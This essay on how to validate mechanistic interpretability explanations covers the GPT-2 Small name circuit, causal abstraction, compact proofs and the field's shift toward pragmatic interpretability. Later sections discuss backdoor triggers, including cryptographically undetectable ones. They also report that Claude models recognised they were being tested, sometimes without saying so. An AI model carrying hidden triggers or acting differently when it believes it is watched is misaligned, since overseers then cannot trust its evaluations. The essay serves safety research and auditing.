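*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 Small completes texts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model gives the right name (here Mary) a higher probability than the other name 99.3% of the time. A simple procedure gives the same answer by finding all the names so far, dropping any that occurs twice, and outputting the one left.

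The team traced this behaviour to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Some of these heads detect that John has already appeared, others stop later heads from attending to John, and the later heads copy the name that still gets attention. Researchers call such a set of parts a circuit. To run the circuit alone, the team replaced the output of every other head with its average over similar sentences about three unrelated people. They left the feed-forward layers in place and did not explain them.

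Wang and colleagues tested the circuit in three ways:

- **Faithfulness:** the circuit should do the task about as well as the whole model. The model's score for the right name exceeded its score for the wrong one by 3.56 on average. The circuit's average was within 0.46 of that, so it kept 87% of the difference.
- **Completeness:** removing the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model should leave the two with similar scores.
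- **Minimality:** every head in the circuit should make a difference, at least once certain other heads are gone.

"Completeness" here means that the circuit contains every part the model uses for the task, which is a narrower sense than agreement with nothing left over. Faithfulness cannot establish this, because if a model had two identical circuits and either was enough for the task, an explanation that mentioned only one would be perfectly faithful but incomplete. GPT-2 Small has spare parts of this kind. When the team removed all the main name-copying heads, the score fell by only 5%, because other heads took over.

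The circuit includes these backup heads, and it passed when the team removed random sets of heads or whole groups. But 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, too many to test. When the team chose heads one at a time to maximize the mismatch, it found sets for which the circuit and the model differed by up to 3.09, nearly as much as the whole original score. The team could not interpret most of those sets. A smaller circuit without the backup heads came closer to the model's average, within 0.1, although it was clearly less complete.

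Minimality is the easiest of these tests for an automaton, because the Myhill–Nerode theorem gives an exact criterion for it. Testing faithfulness only requires comparing outputs, but the comparison should be string by string, because two averages can be equal even if the automaton is overconfident on half the strings and underconfident on the other half. Testing completeness first requires specifying which parts of the network correspond to which states and transitions.

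The circuit study also shows how well an explanation holds for inputs other than those it was based on. If the model removes every name that occurs twice, it should make more mistakes on a passage that repeats both names. When the team added sentences like "Mary had a good day" in the middle, the model ranked the wrong name above the right one 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence repeated John instead, the rate was 0.4%. This is good evidence that the explanation is partly right. But the procedure would remove both names in the harder passages, so it cannot explain why the model was still right in more than three quarters of them.

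Automatically found circuits can do poorly on other variations of the task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) limits each circuit to 5% of GPT-2's connections. In one comparison, a circuit found on sentences about two people had a faithfulness of 0.07 on such sentences and −0.62 on sentences about three. The circuit was already poor on two-person sentences, so the drop is weak evidence about better circuits. But it shows why a faithfulness score means little without a description of the test sentences.

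### Swapping one state for another

An automaton can produce all the same outputs as a network and still describe the wrong process. Causal abstraction, which Atticus Geiger and colleagues applied to neural networks in 2021, tests the process. The researcher matches each variable in the explanation with part of the network. The explanation passes if changing a variable affects its output in the same way that changing the matching part affects the network's output.

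A convenient way to make the change is to copy a value from another input. For example, after three symbols, the two-state machine for PARITY is in Even on the string 1011 and in Odd on 0100. If we switch it to Odd at that point in 1011, the remaining 1 takes it to Even, and its answer changes from yes to no. If some part of a network holds the machine's state, copying that part's activations from the run on 0100 into the run on 1011 should change the network's answer too.

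The two-state machine fails the causal abstraction test for a one-layer transformer that counts 1s, even if the network never makes a mistake, because the head at the fourth position reads the original symbols rather than an earlier state. An explanation whose variable is the number of 1s so far can pass. Replacing a count of 3 with a count of 2 just before the feed-forward layer should turn "odd" into "even". Causal abstraction can therefore distinguish two explanations that agree on every output.

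Zhang and colleagues ran a test of this kind on networks that write down their states, by inserting false states into the text. The latest written token passed the test as the whole state only in networks that had not been trained on such errors.

Passing such a test shows more than that the answers match, but only for the swaps that were tried. Even a thousand strings give a million ordered pairs, each with many positions at which to swap. The test can also miss parts of the network that the explanation leaves out, because a part that is inactive on all the chosen strings will not affect any of the swaps, even if it is active on other strings.

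An explanation can also describe structure that isn't there. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and found regions that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. To demonstrate the danger, they had checked many regions without correcting for chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) warns that feature dictionaries and even causal analyses can give plausible explanations of networks with random, untrained parameters. It recommends treating an explanation as a statistical estimate and testing it against explicit alternatives. For an extracted automaton, this would mean running the same procedure on an untrained network and checking that rival machines of similar size do worse.

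### Proofs that get shorter with understanding

A proof can cover inputs that nobody has tried. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 one-layer transformers to output the largest of four integers from 0 to 63. There are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible sequences, few enough to run them all, and the models got 99.92% of them right on average.

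Running the model on every sequence proves that figure but requires no understanding of how the model works. The team measures how much a proof leaves unexplained by counting the separate values it accepts without explanation. For this proof, the count is 2³⁰, one for each combination of a sequence and a possible answer. Such a proof is the same kind of object as the table that lists every possible window of a language model.

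The networks in fact work simply. The attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number one below it, and then copies what it attends to, so the largest number wins. A proof can use this to examine far fewer cases. One version considers only sequences with at most three different numbers, namely the largest, the last and one other. It uses the worst of these cases to cover the mixed sequences, and it also assumes the worst about the order of the numbers. Shorter proofs replace more of the network's arithmetic with the explanation:

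| Proof | Operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Check the simplified sequences | 2²⁵ | 95.31% |
| Use more of the explanation | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Reduce the last number's direct effect to its main pattern | 2²¹ | 0.0003% |

Gross and colleagues find that shorter proofs require more understanding, and that a more accurate explanation gives a better guarantee for a proof of the same length. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends using such proofs to grade any account of a network's mechanism, because this rewards both accuracy and simplicity.

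In the last row, the networks were as accurate as before, but the proof could guarantee correct answers on only about 57 of the 16.8 million sequences. A proof has to cover the worst case for whatever the explanation omits. If a hundred omitted terms each have size 0.01 and random signs, they typically add up to about 0.1, but without information about the signs, the proof must allow for 1. Gross and colleagues call these omitted terms structureless errors and consider the way they compound a key obstacle. Their networks had one layer and one head, and the problem should be worse in a network with dozens of layers.

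The score in such a proof could be the model's agreement with an automaton, including on the model's mistakes, instead of its accuracy. The proof would then certify the explanation itself. For an RNN, this can take very little work. Suppose one number in its memory lies between 0 and 0.2 after an even number of 1s and between 0.8 and 1 after an odd number. Four facts are enough to prove that the two-state PARITY machine is exact: from anywhere in either range, a 0 leaves the number in that range and a 1 moves it to the other, whatever the rest of the memory contains. Each step preserves the match, so the proof holds for strings of every length. It also answers Kolen's objection, provided the four facts hold for every value in the ranges and not just for a sample.

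A transformer offers no such starting point, because its latest vector does not determine the next one. Each network needs its own argument, and finding one is intractable in the worst case, because even checking that a network rejects every string is EXPSPACE-complete for some types of transformer.

A guarantee below 100% also allows for errors, and it does not by itself identify the sequences where they occur. With a bound of 95.31%, up to about 787,000 of the 16.8 million sequences could be wrong, although the actual number of errors was nearer 13,000.

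### One response in a million

An explanation that correctly predicts all but one in a million of a model's responses would be very successful by the field's usual standards, but it would still mispredict 1,000 responses out of a billion. There is no reason to expect those responses to be harmless. A model's strangest behaviour is likely to occur on strange inputs, which an explanation fitted to ordinary text covers worst.

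An auditor can test for errors this rare, but needs about three million random tests without a mismatch to be 95% confident that the error rate is below one in a million. The result applies only to inputs from the same source as the tests. People who want a model to misbehave choose their prompts deliberately, and once they find one that works, they can reuse it, however rarely ordinary users would have come across it.

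Even the toy networks that find the largest number have inputs of this sort. In a typical one, the account of copying fails for the numbers from 0 to 6. This matters only if all four numbers are that small, which happens in 7⁴ = 2,401 sequences, or about one in 7,000. Someone who checked the account on 1,000 random sequences would have an 87% chance of seeing none of them. But the exceptions all lie in one corner of the input space, so a user who worked only with numbers this small would see only exceptions.

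A hidden trigger is the extreme case. Suppose a model behaves well until a particular phrase of ten tokens appears in its input, and does something harmful from then on. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, ten random tokens match the phrase about once in 10⁴⁷ attempts. A one-state automaton that predicts good behavior on every input would almost certainly pass every random test anyone could run. The exact automaton has eleven states, ten to track how many tokens of the phrase have matched so far (zero to nine) and one for after the trigger. The two automata differ by only ten states and agree on almost every input, but a safety auditor needs those ten states to find the harmful behavior.

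Testing more cleverly is not enough either. Shafi Goldwasser and three colleagues showed in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone can plant a trigger in a model that works like a digital signature. Anyone who can only query the original and altered models cannot feasibly find an input on which they differ. For some simple kinds of model, even seeing all the parameters does not help. In other cases, a person who understood the mechanism might notice that the network was checking a signature, without being able to produce one. This is a good reason to study mechanisms as well as outputs, though such study may not succeed.

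Even a proof that a model behaves well on 99.9999% of inputs does not rule out a trigger among the rest. Ruling one out requires a statement about every input. Such statements are sometimes easy to prove about the software around a model, as with the agent that has no command for deleting files, but they are much harder to prove about the model itself.

### Full understanding as a research goal

Hope for certainty was once a common reason to do this research. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, described the aim as something like a very accurate MRI scan that would "fully reveal the inner workings of an AI model", and thought recent breakthroughs had put the field on the right track. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, recalls the old plan as reverse engineering a model completely so that researchers could "say for sure there's no deception there".

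*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest case for reverse engineering. It defines understanding a network's decisions as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict what it does, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to achieve some other practical goal. The first standard is much stricter, because predicting behaviour on arbitrary inputs would rule out hidden triggers, whereas a practical goal may require only a rough idea of one mechanism.

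Proponents of reverse engineering argue that models do not solve problems as people do, so researchers who look only for familiar concepts will miss the methods models use. A small transformer learned to add numbers that wrap around, like the hours on a clock, using a method based on waves that researchers recognised only afterwards. Image models have identified fish by the fingers of the fishermen holding them. To find such methods, researchers must break the network into parts, work out what each part does and test the result.

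The first of these steps is already a problem. Single neurons and attention heads often respond to several unrelated things, so the parts that engineers built are not obviously the parts to explain. Sharkey and colleagues think the alternatives lack solid theoretical foundations. These alternatives include sparse autoencoders, which leave part of every activation unexplained.

In December 2025, eight researchers at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team had moved from ambitious reverse engineering to problems it could make measurable progress on. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, attributed the change mainly to the team's experience. The team spent most of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, and for the first half of that year it improved their scores without learning whether they were useful. When it tried them on concrete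 tasks, they were good at suggesting unexpected hypotheses, but simpler methods were better at detecting or changing a concept the researchers already had in mind.

A case at Anthropic supports the same point. Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved perfectly in tests of misalignment, but it had recognised that it was being tested. Researchers computed the difference between its activations on prompts about tests and on prompts about real users, then subtracted it while the model ran. This seemed to stop the model from treating the situation as a test, so they could use their evaluations again. The method required almost no understanding of the network, and Nanda says the long pursuit of near-complete understanding had contributed nothing to it.

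A year later, Lindsey (2026) described a similar shift by Anthropic's team in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The team had long aimed to understand networks' mechanisms fully, but a complete account proved difficult, and the team now puts more weight on work that could help with safety within about 18 months. Newer models also solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading their text reveals less, and investigators increasingly need to find out why a model did something harmful.

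In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model to describe an activation vector in words and another to reconstruct the vector from the description. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed that the model sometimes believed it was being tested without saying so. Training rewards accurate reconstruction but does not directly reward true descriptions, so the team confirmed its findings by other means. Lindsey reports that monitors based on such tools are in use but are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

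Critics of the pragmatic turn reply that people who make important discoveries can rarely say in advance what they will be useful for. Newton could not have listed the applications of mechanics before he had worked out mechanics. A field that drops every question that has no foreseeable use may never find the theory that would make full understanding possible. DeepMind's researchers accept that some people should keep trying and might succeed, but they think too many researchers already follow their curiosity, because most of them enjoy it. The two sides can both be right, since the critics are describing how breakthroughs happen and DeepMind's researchers are deciding how a particular team should spend next year. But the successes of the new approach don't answer the critics' further point that a monitor that catches many problems does not assure us that there are none. Only something close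 to full understanding was expected to provide that assurance.

Others think the old goal is closer than it seemed. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the early evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. Preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B by Goodfire, the interpretability company where Cammarata works, treat each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Roughly 90% of these halves have one main job, about 7% have two related ones, and 2–4% are not yet understood. A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports that neurons are sparse, easy to describe and predictable.

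If these results hold up, they remove a large obstacle to the first step of reverse engineering, but they are not yet a complete explanation. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million such neurons, so 2–4% of the halves is 65,000 to 130,000, easily enough to contain a trigger. Knowing what each neuron does is also not enough to know what the neurons compute together. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) raises the problem of rare inputs, asks which texts Goodfire used, and suggests that it try gibberish, malicious prompts and the odd tokens that make models behave erratically. The post argues that a theory is useful when it works on unfamiliar cases, and that an explanation of a model should at least give us more information than the prompt does.

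None of these positions rests on theorems about formal languages. Nanda argues from a year of disappointing experiments, Lindsey from the needs of safety work, Cammarata from neurons that he and his colleagues have inspected, and the critics from the history of science. The theorems would not have settled the question either. A reverse engineer who finds that a network counts 1s has succeeded, even though no finite automaton matches that count at every length. Rice's theorem also does not rule out understanding a particular model. The laboratories gave up the search for complete explanations because it was slow and other work was more urgent, but neither reason implies that such explanations do not exist.

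### Stating the claim

A claim to understand a model completely can be true, false or empty depending on details that it often leaves out. At a minimum, it should state which inputs it covers and how likely each is, how closely the explanation must match, how long the inputs may be, what the system can remember outside its window, and how anyone checked the match. Three systems described so far allow a claim with all of these filled in:

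| | Counter from −5 to +5 | Network that finds the largest number | System that applies 2,027 rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the claim is | the counter gives the same answers as an averaging network | the network outputs the largest number | the model applies every rule correctly |
| Inputs | all strings of 0s and 1s | all sequences of numbers from 0 to 63, equally likely | any starting text for the machine |
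| Tolerance | every yes or no must match, but not the probabilities | at least 95.31% correct, on average over 151 networks | none |
| Length limit | 10 symbols | 4 numbers | none |
| Outside memory | none | none | a string of unlimited length |
| How to check | compare all 2,046 non-empty strings | a proof of about 2²⁵ operations | test each rule once, with deterministic software |

Changing one entry can make a claim false. The counter gets a string wrong at eleven symbols. Testing each of the 2,027 rules once would not be enough if the software were not deterministic. Retraining a network from a new random start produces a new system, and so does updating its parameters.

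The entries also show which claims are worth making. The claim about the 2,027 rules covers inputs of any length, but it does not establish whether the system will ever stop. The claim about the largest number covers millions of inputs without anyone needing to check each one, but it permits errors on almost one in twenty of them.

The claim about the circuit in GPT-2 Small is unusually precise for one about a behaviour of a real language model. It covers text of a sentence or two that a program generated from 15 templates, and its tolerance is 13% of an average score. Wang and colleagues checked the circuit by removing sets of heads, and reported the sets on which it failed. An auditor who wants to know what GPT-2 Small does with names in other kinds of text would have to start again.
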